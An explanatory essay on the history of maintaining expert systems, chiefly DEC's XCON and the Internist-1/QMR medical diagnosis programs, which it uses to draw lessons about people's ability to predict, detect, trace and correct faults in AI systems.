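# Maintenance failures in expert systems and what they imply for overseeing AI

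## What is an expert system, and what does maintaining one involve?

An expert system is a computer program that does a specialist's task by applying stored knowledge, which its builders take from experts or their literature. Work on the first expert systems began in the mid-1960s, and commercial enthusiasm peaked in the 1980s. Two of the best known are MYCIN, a Stanford University program that advised physicians on bacterial infections, and XCON (earlier R1), which the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to check customers' computer orders for missing parts and plan how to assemble the computers.

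Some expert systems grew until no one person could predict what a change would do. People who supervise today's AI systems only partly understand how those systems work, and their problem looks similar. Expert systems are a useful comparison because their builders wrote the knowledge down in a form that a trained person could read, item by item. If people still couldn't predict the effects of changes, something other than unreadable contents must have caused the problem.

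Definitions of "expert system" vary in how much they require. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, took "expert" to imply both narrow specialisation and competence. Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984), in *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, required expert-level solutions to complex problems, workings that people can understand, and enough flexibility to take in new knowledge easily. A program that nobody can safely update is no longer an expert system by their definition, even if it gives good advice.

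### The parts, and a small example

The knowledge base holds all the program's stored knowledge of its subject. In many expert systems it is a set of rules, also called a rule base, and each rule gives the conclusion or action that follows if certain conditions hold. Working memory holds the facts of the current case and changes as the program runs. The inference engine finds the rules whose conditions match those facts and applies one of them. Several rules often match at once, so the engine needs a method for picking one, called conflict resolution.

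A standard classroom example is Bagger, a program that packs groceries. The four rules below follow the version in UNSW's *Rule-Based Systems*, a set of lecture slides:

- Rule 1: If the step is "check the order", and the order includes chips, and it includes no soft drink, then add a large bottle of soft drink.
- Rule 2: If the step is "check the order", then end that step and start "pack large items".
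- Rule 3: If the step is "pack large items", and a large item is waiting, and a large bottle is waiting, and a bag holds fewer than six large items, then put the bottle in that bag.
- Rule 4: If the step is "pack large items", and a large item is waiting, and a bag holds fewer than six large items, then put the item in that bag.

When two rules conflict, the engine uses the more specific one, which has all the conditions of the other plus additional ones.

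| Cycle | Rules that match | Rule applied | Working memory afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | Step: check the order. Bag: empty. Waiting: granola, chips |
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 | Step: check the order. Bag: empty. Waiting: granola, chips, soft drink |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | Step: pack large items. Bag: empty. Waiting: granola, chips, soft drink |
| 3 | 3 and 4 | 3 | Step: pack large items. Bag: soft drink. Waiting: granola, chips |
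| 4 | 4 | 4 | Step: pack large items. Bag: soft drink, granola. Waiting: chips |
| 5 | none | none | No change; the program stops |

The program selects Rule 1 in the first cycle, after which the rule stops matching because the order now includes a soft drink. In the third cycle, the program bags the bottle before the box because it prefers the more specific rule. It then halts with the chips still on the counter, since no rule covers medium-sized items.

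In this run, Rule 2 changes one fact, the current step, which lets Rules 3 and 4 match, and no rule calls another. In MIT's *Bagger*, a thirteen-rule version in code, the action part of each rule explicitly lists the facts to add, any facts to delete and a message to print.

The program's behaviour depends on conflict resolution as much as on the rules. If the engine took the first matching rule in a list, and Rule 2 stood above Rule 1, the check would end at once and the customer would get no soft drink. Davis and King, in *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI*, cite a family of programs that the psychologist Allen Newell used to simulate human memory. Some differed only in the order of two rules but behaved very differently. OPS5, the rule language of XCON, combined several criteria for choosing a rule. As UT Austin's *Conflict Resolution* explains, a rule could fire only once on the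 same facts, which prevented loops, and the engine favoured rules that used the newest facts.

Bagger reasons forwards, from facts to conclusions, whereas MYCIN mostly reasoned backwards from a goal, such as the identity of an organism. It retrieved the rules that could establish the goal and made each unknown condition in those rules a new goal, until it reached a question the physician could answer. It also generally applied all the relevant rules instead of choosing one, because a diagnosis should consider all the evidence.

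### Where the rules came from

Knowledge engineers, the people who turn expertise into rules, soon find that experts leave most of it out when simply asked for it. In *Reasoning*, a lecture at MIT, Winston acted as the knowledge engineer and questioned students who had worked as grocery baggers. They offered a few generalities: large items at the bottom, small ones on top, and not too many heavy things in one bag. Nobody mentioned potato chips, or that motor oil should not go in the same bag as meat.

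Winston's remedy was to watch experts handle specific cases, which bring out knowledge they would not have thought to mention. It also helps to ask about things that look alike to an outsider but that the expert treats differently. An engineer who asks about two packets of peas, one of them frozen, learns the word "frozen" and can then write rules that were impossible before. The engineer then builds the program and sees where it fails, as the toy system did on the chips.

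*R1* (McDermott, 1980) describes a similar course on a real task. The first version, built from five or six days of tutoring and repeated reading of two manuals, had fewer than 200 rules about the domain. It configured the simplest orders correctly but made many mistakes on harder ones. For the next four months, experts examined the output and pointed out what was wrong. McDermott would find the rule responsible, ask the expert which of its conditions was at fault, then modify the rule or split it into two rules for situations that the old one had lumped together. R1's domain knowledge almost tripled in that time. MYCIN grew in a similar way, in meetings where Shortliffe could quickly show two physicians, Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline, the consequences of the rules they had just stated.

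A rule base built this way reflects the particular experts who supplied its rules. The first knowledge base of the Dipmeter Advisor, Schlumberger's program for interpreting borehole measurements, came from one expert. According to Bobrow and colleagues, the developers learned only late that his style differed greatly from that of a number of others in the field. A rule base also tends to omit the reasons for its rules. Winston pointed out that a program with a rule for putting potato chips on top when bagging groceries contains nothing about chips getting crushed or customers disliking crushed chips, so anyone who revises the rule has to learn this elsewhere.

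### Why rules looked easy to add

Programmers of earlier systems often wrote facts directly into their code. DENDRAL, a Stanford program that helped chemists work out the structure of molecules, at first stored the atomic weight of carbon inside a function named WEIGHT. According to *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter in the same book on MYCIN, programmers had to change that function whenever they met an element or isotope it did not cover.

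Rules seemed to make programs easier to change, and Davis and King explained why. In a pure rule-based system, the contents of working memory alone determine which rule runs next. An author can therefore add a rule without changing the others, whereas a programmer who adds a procedure to a conventional program must also work out where to call it. Deleting rules seemed safe too. Davis and King observed that many rule-based systems still behave reasonably as rules are removed one after another, while removing an arbitrary procedure generally cripples a conventional program.

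The toy system supports these claims on a very small scale. Packing the chips takes only two new rules. One ends the step "pack large items" and starts "pack medium items"; the other puts a waiting medium item into a bag with room. Rules 1 to 4 don't change, and specificity keeps the new step-changing rule from firing until the large items are in the bag. McDermott similarly called each of R1's rules "a more or less autonomous piece of knowledge".

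Even in theory, how easy it was to add a rule depended on the inference engine. In a backward-chaining system such as MYCIN, the order of rules usually made no difference, so an author could add a new one anywhere. If the engine applied rules in a fixed order, the author had to work out where the new rule belonged, which could be hard.

Davis and King's argument also has a gap. They called a program highly modular if people can change any unit with "no unanticipated change to other functional units", but their reasoning shows only that nobody has to *edit* the old rules when adding a new one. The new rule may still change when the old ones fire, since all of them read and alter the same working memory. Davis and King did warn that a system's overall behaviour "may not be at all evident from a simple review of its rules", even for very simple tasks.

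### Three kinds of maintenance

Maintenance is the work of correcting, updating and extending a system after it has entered use. The same edit can be a correction or an update, depending on what prompted it. For example, the rule about freezer bags in MIT's Bagger covers ice cream but no other frozen food. Widening the rule to include frozen peas would correct an error if the shop had always sold them, but would be an update if the shop had only just started to stock them. Extending the system would mean giving it a new task, such as planning deliveries.

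Maintainers tend to learn of errors through complaints about particular results. A change in the world doesn't show up in the program, so somebody has to watch the shop's shelves, or the medical literature, and know which rules depend on them. Management can postpone or refuse extensions.

Bobrow and colleagues broke down the roughly 2,500 rules that DEC added to the original R1. Somewhat under 40 per cent made major refinements to its knowledge, and another 10 per cent made minor ones to improve the output, so about half of the growth went into doing the original job better. About 35 per cent dealt with new types of computer, and about 15 per cent widened the task to include work such as laying out cables. The 35 per cent is harder to classify because it includes the PDP-11 family, which is older than the VAX computers R1 began with, so some of that work extended R1's scope rather than responding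 to a change in the world. The figures also leave out edits to existing rules.

### What oversight consists of

Oversight is people's ability to judge whether a system is working properly, and to correct or stop it when it is not. It is useful to split this into four abilities:

- predicting behaviour, which means saying in advance what the system will do with a case, or what a proposed change will do to its results;
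- detecting errors, which means noticing that a result is wrong;
- finding the cause, which means tracing a wrong result to the rule, the missing rule or the faulty input behind it;
- correcting without new damage, which means repairing the fault while leaving sound results as they were.

Davis and King came close to this division in a list of questions for anyone designing a system that will accept new rules. They asked who traces a bug, who fixes it, and whether the system can indicate if the new rule will fix the bug or have side effects. Their questions assume that someone has already noticed the bug. That is reasonable for bagging groceries, since anyone can see chips left on the counter, but less reasonable for harder tasks. McDermott reported that in R1's formal validation, a team of six experts spent one to two hours on each order looking for mistakes.

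People can have some of these abilities and lack others. A physician may recognise bad advice without knowing which rule produced it, and an engineer may find the faulty rule within minutes and still be afraid to change it. Someone who can only detect errors can still switch the system off but cannot repair it. To make corrections safer, maintainers often use regression tests, rerunning stored cases after a change to check whether previously correct results still hold. These tests can reveal damage only in the stored cases.

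### Four things "collapse" can mean

People who say that an expert system collapsed may mean any of four outcomes, and evidence that one occurred often doesn't show that another did.

Wrong output is the plainest kind of failure. The system gives bad answers, or more of them than it used to. Unsafe or slow change affects the maintenance work, and users may never notice it, because the system can go on giving good answers while each change takes weeks or breaks something that worked. The time a typical change takes and the number of changes people have to undo are better signs of this problem than rising error rates.

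Whether an organization can afford to maintain an expert system depends on what the system is worth to it. XCON's designers had expected rules to make its knowledge base easier to manage. Bobrow and colleagues reported in 1986 that maintenance still cost a great deal, but they judged the money well spent because the savings were so large. A research group with the same costs and no such savings would have had to give up.

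Finally, an expert system can be abandoned because of any of these problems or for other reasons. Xerox researchers spent three months on a prototype, Darn, for diagnosing faults in a computer disk unit. Repairing the unit was taking up 30 to 50 per cent of the repair group's resources. The researchers then paused work for three months, and by the time they returned, the company had replaced the unit with a new disk that had a single, easily exchanged circuit board. This made Darn's knowledge base obsolete. Darn had never entered regular use, so its abandonment was not a maintenance failure, though a simple count of discontinued expert systems would include it.

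## What happened to XCON as it grew?

Unlike Darn, XCON entered regular use. DEC began running it on real orders in January 1980 and still relied on it in 1987, when it had about eight times as many rules. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University had started writing it in December 1978. He called it XCON for the first few months and then R1, and DEC later went back to XCON.

### From an order to a computer

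DEC let customers combine options freely instead of selling a few standard models, so most of the computers it sold were one of a kind. An order was only a list of parts. Employees called technical editors checked that the parts would work together and drew diagrams for the technicians who assembled the machine. DEC had tried several times to automate this job with conventional programs and failed each time. In *The Formative Years*, his 1981 history of the project, McDermott attributed these failures to the amount of knowledge the task required.

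R1 at first configured only one model, the VAX-11/780. A typical machine had about 90 components, out of 420 that DEC supported for it. Circuit boards went into slots in backplanes, backplanes into boxes and boxes into cabinets, and any backplane, box or cabinet could run out of room. R1 looked up the properties of the parts on the order, added any that were missing, worked out where everything went and printed diagrams of the layout.

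One rule that McDermott published shows how detailed the rules were. It has eight conditions, and its only effect is to start another subtask. The rule applies while R1 is placing boards for one of the machine's data channels, when the next board is a type that connects terminals and R1 has not yet found panel space for it. If a backplane of the right type has enough free slots, and R1 has recorded that backplane's location and current load, R1 stops placing boards and checks the panel space.

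R1 applied about 1,050 rules to an average order. At each step it could proceed in about three ways, but the configuration so far nearly always determined which was right, so R1 seldom had to undo anything.

The choice of the VAX was partly luck. DEC had a bigger problem with an older family, the PDP-11, and the project almost began there. The PDP-11 had more than ten times as many components, and the constraints on combining them were vaguer. McDermott thought that R1 would probably never have been adopted at DEC if he had started with the PDP-11.

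### A test on 50 orders

In October and November 1979, DEC tested whether R1 was good enough to replace human configurers. It ran the 50 most recent orders through the program in batches of ten, and six experts checked the results. They spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about one on each of the rest. After each batch, McDermott corrected the faulty rules, a DEC engineer corrected the faulty component descriptions, and the orders R1 had configured incorrectly went through again with the next batch.

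The experts found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Ten involved a finer level of detail than the human configurers normally worked out. The experts also thought R1 would probably do the job better than people, whose attention sometimes lapses, and DEC decided to use it.

R1 changed after every batch, so the 12 mistakes in 50 orders don't give an error rate for any one version. McDermott's history suggests that the team reran only the incorrect orders. If so, the test could not show whether a repair had made R1 fail on an order it previously got right.

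R1 did less well in regular use than in its test. After the test, people at DEC expected it to configure at least 90 per cent of orders correctly before long, but between May and December 1980 the factory staff who supervised it reported problems with about 40 per cent. The engineer who sorted the reports found five causes in roughly equal numbers: wrong component descriptions, wrong rules, missing rules, data entry mistakes, and confusion by the person reporting the problem. Only the first three were faults in R1's knowledge. If each report concerned one problem, those faults affected about 24 per cent of orders, and another 8 per cent were reported by mistake. McDermott attributed the disappointing results to R1's inexperience, since 50 orders were a tiny fraction of the possible ones.

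Other trouble came from a feature that worked as intended. In July 1980 a factory manager complained that R1 added missing parts to incomplete orders. This shocked the developers, because DEC had wanted the program largely to do that. But about a fifth of orders arrived incomplete, and the factory assembled what it could and asked the customer about the rest. It had no use for a diagram of a machine with parts nobody had ordered. McDermott and two DEC employees changed R1 to configure such orders a second time, leaving out the components that depended on missing ones. The change took less than one person-month. Because the diagrams were correct, experts checking them for errors were unlikely to find this problem.

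### How many rules did XCON have?

Published figures for XCON's size conflict unless one knows the date of each and what it counts. The early ones come from McDermott. Two more come from *R1 And Beyond*, an edited version of a 1983 talk by Polit, who worked on AI at DEC. The figures for 1982 and November 1983 are second-hand. They come from KubeDojo's online history *The Rule-Based Fortune*, which draws on *R1 Revisited* (1984), an article by Judith Bachant of DEC and McDermott about the program's first four years in production. The largest figure comes from *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, by Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987).

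| Date | Rules | Version or occasion | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | about 250 | Demonstration at DEC | McDermott |
| September 1979 | about 750 | Delivery for the acceptance test | McDermott |
| June 1980 | 772 | Original version, in the language OPS4 | McDermott |
| June 1980 | about 500 | Rewritten version, in OPS5 | McDermott |
| December 1980 | about 850 | After six months of additions | McDermott |
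| Early 1981 | about 1,000 | DEC takes over maintenance | Polit |
| 1982 | about 2,000 | In production | KubeDojo |
| 1983 | 2,500 | Polit's conference talk | Polit |
| November 1983 | about 3,300 | Covers all DEC computers sold in volume | KubeDojo |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Successor in preparation | Soloway and colleagues |

The two figures for June 1980 belong to two versions of the program. The original had 772 rules, only 480 of which dealt with configuration; the rest did general work that those rules depended on. Meanwhile, McDermott and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon were rewriting R1 in OPS5, a newer version of the same rule language. They removed about 100 unnecessary rules that only checked whether a subtask was finished, and about 50 that looked up component data. They eliminated about 150 more by merging duplicates and simplifying the program's methods. They also added about 50,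 half of them for new abilities.

The rewrite took one person about four months, while just translating the old rules would have taken a few weeks. Both the time and the saving surprised McDermott. He concluded that a program like R1 has to grow piece by piece, but that this tends to make its knowledge base "convoluted" and harder for a maintainer to understand. He expected R1 to need more than one rewrite.

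By December the rule count had passed its old level, and new duties accounted for most of the growth in those six months. Of the 350 new rules, about 50 were for the second pass for incomplete orders, about 100 for customers' special requirements, and about 100 for planning the layout of cabinets on the floor. The remaining 100 or so filled gaps that the problem reports had revealed.

The number 2,500 also has two meanings. Polit gave it as XCON's total number of rules in 1983, while Bobrow and colleagues used about the same number for the rules DEC had *added* to the original program. Adding 2,500 to the original 750 or 800 gives roughly 3,300, which matches the total for November 1983. XCON had outgrown Polit's figure by the time his article came out, a year or so after his talk, and readers can easily mistake 2,500 for its final size. The figure of 6,200 may not be its final size either,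 since DEC was still using and changing XCON when Soloway and colleagues wrote.

Computers handled this growth fairly well. R1's processor time per order rose from about 2.5 minutes at the end of 1979 to about 15 by August 1980, mainly because orders had become more complex, a fifth of them now went through twice, and DEC had moved the program to a slower machine. The number of rules had much less effect, because the time for each step hardly depended on it. A faster inference engine, in preparation in 1981, was expected to cut the average to about 1.5 minutes.

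The maintainers' work was harder to speed up. Soloway and colleagues reported that about half of XCON's rules changed every year, or about 60 a week for a system of 6,200 rules. Many of these changes were probably updates rather than repairs. Wright (1993), in a paper on a different configurator, cites DEC's estimate that 40 to 50 per cent of its product knowledge changed each year. At that rate, even a rule base that was entirely correct at first would have been badly out of date within a year if nobody had updated it.

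### The people who maintained it

In early 1980 very few people looked after R1. The technical editor who had configured the VAX-11/780 by hand became R1's "supervisor" and checked each diagram before the technicians used it. One engineer corrected the component descriptions. McDermott repaired the rules himself on monthly visits.

DEC spent several months deciding where a permanent XCON group belonged in the company and who should run it. By the end of 1980 the group had 12 members: a manager, three people who collected component data, five who worked on the rules, and three who worked on getting information to and from the factories and offices that used XCON. The five who worked on the rules had very different backgrounds, and some had almost no programming experience.

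Polit described the handover as successful but difficult. Most of the maintainers were DEC engineers without expertise in AI, and none knew the language McDermott had used to write the program. Polit says this was OPS4, while McDermott says they learned OPS5. Both could be right, because DEC received the OPS4 version in September 1979 and hired the maintainers in 1980, around the time of the rewrite in OPS5. Each person took about three months to learn the language, but the group took about a year to take over from Carnegie Mellon, even with a good deal of help, so the language can't have been the only obstacle. The maintainers also had to learn how to get knowledge from experts and become familiar with several hundred rules that other people had written.

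DEC soon ran short of trained maintainers again. Carnegie Mellon had designed a second program, XSEL, which helped sales staff put together orders and passed them to XCON. XCON's maintainers had no time to look after XSEL too, so DEC had to train more people. It then set up a permanent training programme, with a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship at a university or in one of DEC's own AI groups. Together these took about a year, as long as the first group had needed. The programme was meant to produce people who could support existing systems, not researchers.

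According to KubeDojo, former technical editors also reviewed XCON's output, reported problems and acted as mentors. DEC therefore still had people who could recognise a bad configuration from having done the job themselves. This helped DEC detect errors, but not necessarily find the faulty rule among several thousand.

### Did XCON collapse?

Of the four things that "collapse" can mean, wrong output fits XCON least. *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a Middlesex University lecture note, says XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with an accuracy of 95 to 98 per cent, and Soloway and colleagues called its performance satisfactory a year later. Some retellings nevertheless suggest that the program stopped working. The same lecture note, for example, says DEC needed expensive rewriting to restore the system's operation.

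The note doesn't explain how that accuracy was measured, so comparing it closely with the reports from 1980 is risky. Still, a fall from faults in about 24 per cent of orders to between 2 and 5 per cent would be a large improvement, especially while the rule base grew several times over. KubeDojo describes a similar trend in Bachant and McDermott's account of the first four years: missing and incorrect rules became rarer, while missing component descriptions and new products kept causing trouble. XCON never became free of errors, and McDermott had not expected it to. In 1981 he worried that some of its supporters at DEC saw it as an ordinary program that could be finished, and had not accepted that it would always make mistakes.

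In 1981 McDermott reported that the second pass and the special customer requirements, neither of which he had planned for, had been added "with virtually no change to the rules already there". By 1987 Soloway and colleagues found XCON increasingly difficult to change. It now had thousands of rules, and because they shared a working memory, they could affect one another in ways the people who wrote them had not foreseen.

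The 1987 assessment is a judgement by people close to the project. Bachant, who co-wrote it, also published a chapter on RIME, a new rule language that DEC had developed to make maintenance easier and was using to write XCON's successor. She therefore had some reason to stress how hard the old program was to change, but no such reason to call its performance satisfactory, which makes that part of the assessment easier to trust.

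DEC's decision to rewrite XCON is better evidence than anyone's description that the program had become hard to change. Companies don't usually pay for a new programming language and a second version of a working program unless changing the old one has become expensive. The decision also bears out McDermott's forecast that one rewrite would not be enough. DEC was still changing about half the rules every year, though its engineers found the work harder and harder, so "slow or unsafe change" describes XCON only in the sense that each change took more effort. The rate of change doesn't show how often a change broke something that had worked.

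Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest expense of an expert system, larger than building it. The figure usually set against this expense is the $25 million a year that XCON is said to have saved DEC. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*, a magazine report from the years when XCON was in use, states the figure as fact. The Middlesex lecture note is more cautious, saying that XCON "was reckoned" to save that much. Neither source names who worked it out. It may be DEC's own estimate, and it is unclear whether it allows for the cost of upkeep. The Time report also misdates XCON's entry into service, giving 1981 instead of 1980.

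Even so, the margin was probably wide. The group that took over in 1980 had 12 members, and even a hundred maintainers at $100,000 each would have cost $10 million a year. The estimate would have to be far too high for XCON to have been a bad investment, which fits Bobrow and colleagues' 1986 verdict.

XCON had not become an embarrassment by the end of the 1980s. *Expert systems for configuration at Digital* (1989), by Barker and O'Connor of DEC's team, reviews a decade of building configuration systems, of which XCON was the first. The historical record after that is thin, and it is not clear when DEC stopped using XCON or whether the difficulty of maintaining it had anything to do with the decision.

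DEC had larger problems by then. Gary Flood, a trade journalist writing when Compaq took over DEC in 1998, dated the decline of the Boston-area computer makers to the late 1980s, when DEC was rewriting XCON. A configurator is useful only while its owner sells the computers it configures, so XCON could have gone out of use in the 1990s regardless of how hard its rules were to change.

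## What did it take to keep medical expert systems current?

DEC changed about half of XCON's rules every year, largely because its products kept changing. Diseases change much more slowly than computers, but medical expert systems still needed maintenance. Internist-1, built at the University of Pittsburgh, covered much of internal medicine, and physicians kept its knowledge base in working order for decades. GARVAN-ES1, built at the Garvan Institute in Sydney, interpreted only thyroid tests, yet its rules grew steadily more complicated.

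### Disease profiles

The Internist-1 project started in the early 1970s. Its medical knowledge came from Jack Myers, who had just stepped down as Pittsburgh's chairman of medicine. Other doctors consulted him about their most puzzling patients. Harry Pople, a computer scientist, designed the reasoning methods. Randolph Miller joined them as a medical student in 1973 and later led work on the program's successor. *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (Miller, 2010) is his first-hand account.

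Pople began by having Myers think aloud over difficult cases, and the first program reasoned from the causes of disease. Its running time grew exponentially with the number of findings in a case, so the team abandoned it after a year. Myers then suggested a simpler program that would store a list for each disease, which the team called a disease profile. The list contained the findings that patients with the disease can have, including symptoms, physical signs, laboratory results and facts from the patient's history.

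Each entry in a profile has two numbers. The evoking strength, from 0 to 5, is how strongly the finding should make a doctor think of the disease. The frequency, from 1 to 5, is how often patients with the disease have the finding. Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, printed the whole profile for alcoholic hepatitis, a liver inflammation caused by drinking. Three of its lines are:

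| Finding | Evoking strength | Frequency | What the numbers mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | 0 | 4 | Most patients have it, but it is too common in other illnesses to suggest this one |
| Jaundice | 1 | 3 | About half of patients have it, but alcoholic hepatitis is an unusual cause of jaundice |
| Mallory bodies (protein clumps) in a liver biopsy | 3 | 3 | About half of patients have them, and alcoholic hepatitis is their most common cause |

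The program used these numbers to score each disease. Each finding that the patient had and the disease could explain added 1, 4, 10, 20, 40 or 80 points, for evoking strengths from 0 to 5. Each expected finding that the patient lacked subtracted 1, 4, 7, 15 or 30 points, for frequencies from 1 to 5. Based on these three lines, a patient with fever and Mallory bodies but no jaundice would score 1 + 20 − 7 = 14 for alcoholic hepatitis.

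The program also subtracted 2 to 40 points for each finding the disease could not explain. The amount depended on a third number, the finding's import, which measures how much any diagnosis needs to account for it. If a finding of medium import was missing from the profile, the program would subtract 10 points, lowering the score to 4.

Internist-1's disease profiles contained no instructions about what to do next. Van Ginneken (1999), in *Diagnostic Support*, contrasts this with MYCIN, whose rules mixed medical facts with such instructions, and argues that it made Internist-1 easier to maintain. Physicians could maintain the profiles with little help from knowledge engineers, and adding a finding to one profile left the others unchanged. The addition could still change a diagnosis, because the program ranked diseases against each other and a disease that gained points might overtake the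 correct one.

### The work behind a profile

Most expert systems got their knowledge from interviews. Myers had a photographic memory and spent 20 hours a week in the library, but he decided to base the profiles on published research rather than on what he remembered. The team listed a finding only if two separate groups had reported it in patients they had observed themselves.

Volunteers drafted many of the profiles. They were medical students, hospital residents and faculty members who joined the project because of Myers's reputation. A volunteer picked a disease missing from the knowledge base, then read the textbooks and 50 to 250 journal articles, which typically took two to four weeks of full-time work. After asking specialists about any inconsistencies, the volunteer brought the draft to a seminar led by Myers, where the team compared it with the profiles of similar diseases. An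 average profile had 85 findings and eight to ten links to related disorders.

By 1982 the knowledge base had more than 500 profiles, and Miller and colleagues estimated that it had taken 15 person-years. That is only about a week and a half per profile, so either the early ones went faster or the estimate left out some of the volunteers' time. By 2010 Miller put the total for construction and maintenance at about 50 person-years. On these figures, about 70 per cent of the work came after the program covered 500 diseases. Some of that went into new profiles, but a budget for the first version alone would have left out most of the work.

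### Keeping 500 profiles up to date

Miller estimates that 1 to 3 per cent of the known findings of a typical disease change each year, or one to three entries in an average profile. At that pace, half of a profile would change in 23 to 69 years, whereas half of XCON's rules changed in one year.

The team had partly chosen this slow pace. Internist-1 stored what untreated diseases do to patients and gave no advice on treatment. According to Miller, knowledge about the best treatments has a half-life of a few years, so a knowledge base of therapies would have taken far more work. He also warns against including the newest theories of how diseases arise, because experts disagree about them and they change quickly. A 1970s project called the Hepatitis Knowledge Base ran into this problem.

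Maintenance still took considerable work. With 85 findings each, 500 profiles contain more than 40,000 entries, and roughly 400 to 1,300 of them would need changing every year. Miller describes maintenance as an almost daily activity. Team members watched the medical literature for new reports and reviewed each disease from scratch every five to ten years, or sooner if something important appeared. Legionnaires' disease, for example, was new in 1976, and the first profile had to rely on scattered reports of single patients. When hospitals began publishing larger series of cases a few years later, Myers rebuilt the profile.

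New profiles also exposed gaps in old ones. If the profile for tuberculosis that had spread through the body listed urinary and genital findings, and the new profile for a similarly widespread fungal infection did not, someone went back to the library to check whether the difference was real.

When the program got a case wrong and a biopsy, autopsy or other conclusive test had established the right diagnosis, Myers usually investigated the error, which he called an "autopsy on the system". He changed the knowledge base only if he found published evidence that filled a gap, even when a small adjustment to the numbers would have produced the right answer. This policy left some errors in place, but it prevented changes that would have distorted the profile of a common disease to fit one unusual case, and it meant later maintainers could check the entries against the literature.

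The team immediately tested each new profile on an artificial case with all the textbook signs of the disease, then on harder cases from journals and local hospitals. It named and stored every case, and had about 2,000 after two decades. Every two to three years, it reran all the textbook cases to check that later changes had not spoiled any diagnoses.

These regression tests were more thorough than anything McDermott described for R1, but a harmful change could still go unnoticed for two years or more, and by then many other changes might also be responsible. The textbook cases were also the easiest ones, so the program could get much worse at diagnosing a disease before it failed on them. Stored cases need upkeep as well, since new terms or a revised diagnosis can make them out of date. Menzies (1999), in *Knowledge maintenance*, calls this the recursive maintenance problem: any knowledge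 that people use to maintain a knowledge base has to be maintained too.

### The successor that needed a person-century

In a 1982 evaluation, Miller and colleagues ran Internist-1 on 19 diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It did about as well as the doctors who had treated the patients, but worse than the experts whom the journal had asked to discuss the cases. Miller and colleagues concluded that it was not yet reliable enough for clinical use.

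Some of the trouble was that a profile had no proper way to record how severe a finding was or when it appeared. Miller gives the example of a patient whose pain starts around the navel, moves to the lower right of the abdomen within hours and is followed by fever, a sequence that suggests appendicitis. A patient with Crohn's disease, a chronic bowel inflammation, might have the same findings in a different order and over a much longer time. Internist-1 could distinguish the two only by whether the user entered the abdominal pain as "acute" or "chronic". It also couldn't reason about anatomy, as neurologists do when they first ask where in the nervous system the damage must be.

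Pople set out to fix these problems with new algorithms, called Internist-II and then CADUCEUS. These algorithms needed much richer profiles that included the time course and severity of each disease. Myers soon became frustrated by the amount of work. He remarked that he had already spent a person-decade on Internist-1's knowledge base and did not have a person-century left to build the new one.

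The person-century was a quip, and no one seems to have measured the actual effort. But the work would probably have been hard however many people did it. Researchers had no common way of describing how an illness unfolds, and few published case series covered it, so much of the information was not in the literature. Myers could have filled the gaps from his own judgement, but only by giving up the rule that every finding needed two independent reports.

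Miller and Myers instead kept the profiles as they were and wrote a new program around them for personal computers, Quick Medical Reference (QMR). An Internist-1 consultation took 60 to 90 minutes of a doctor's time and required an account on a computer at Stanford. QMR took seconds or minutes to answer narrower questions, such as which findings best confirm a suspicion of lupus or which diseases fit a handful of symptoms. Miller had come to think that most doctors keep some diagnostic ability when they meet a hard case, and so would get more help from a quick reference tool than from a program that took over the diagnosis.

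This choice meant accepting Internist-1's weaknesses in handling time and severity. Storing the knowledge separately from the program let the team replace the whole inference engine and keep more than a decade of work on the profiles.

### Could anyone else do Myers's job?

Besides supplying facts, Myers created the standard names for findings, led the review seminars, investigated the failures and was a main source of the evoking strengths. He had already finished a distinguished career, so he could spend years on profiles without worrying about tenure. Few research groups have such a person, and a knowledge base that depends on one is in danger when that person retires.

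The evoking strengths were the least documented part of his contribution. Miller says the literature firmly supported the frequencies, since a contributor could count how many published cases had a finding, but the 1982 paper calls all the numbers "judgmental" because medical journals seldom contained true quantitative data. Assigning evoking strengths became easier once about half of the knowledge base existed. A maintainer could then look up the values other diseases had for the same finding, so new entries came to depend partly on the consistency of the old ones.

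In the early 1990s Nunzia Giuse and colleagues tested whether other people could use Myers's method. Clinical experts at seven distant sites each wrote a profile for perinephric abscess, a collection of pus around the kidney. All of them received the same instructions and 109 articles, along with an editing program called QMR-KAT, which enforced consistent practice. Miller, a coauthor of the study, reports that the profiles were remarkably similar and that the similarity was statistically significant.

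The result is encouraging, but it covers only one disease. The researchers had also done the literature search in advance, so the study did not test whether seven people would find the same articles. It tested writing a new profile, whereas Myers's successors would mostly be revising old ones in a knowledge base that had to stay consistent. Even a new profile could require revisions to others, since maintainers had to check whether any finding it introduced also belonged in the profiles of other diseases.

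QMR-KAT made such revisions easier to check. For each entry, it stored the supporting articles, how authoritative each one was, and the numbers they reported, such as 15 of 31 patients having the finding. It could suggest a frequency by averaging across the articles. Unlike someone puzzling over Winston's rule about potato chips, a maintainer who doubted an entry could see where it came from, even if Myers was no longer there to ask.

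### How QMR ended

In 1990 Fred Masarie, who had written much of QMR with Miller, left the university and started a company to sell the program. First Databank, a subsidiary of the Hearst Corporation, bought the company a year or two later. Sales eventually faltered, and by 2010 QMR was no longer on the market.

Miller hypothesizes that First Databank did not train its customers well enough. Before QMR went on sale, the Pittsburgh team had given free copies to doctors who attended a tutorial lasting three half-days. The doctors expected functions that QMR didn't have and were unaware of some that it did. An hour's lecture made little difference. The doctors became regular users only if they worked on problems of their own with an experienced user beside them.

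Van Ginneken had pointed to another obstacle in 1999, while praising QMR as a powerful diagnostic aid. Like most such programs, it was not connected to hospitals' patient records, so busy doctors had to type in findings that were already on file, if only on paper. Doctors who felt sure of a diagnosis would not consult it, even when they were wrong. Both explanations concern the people who used QMR, and neither suggests that its knowledge base had become impossible to change.

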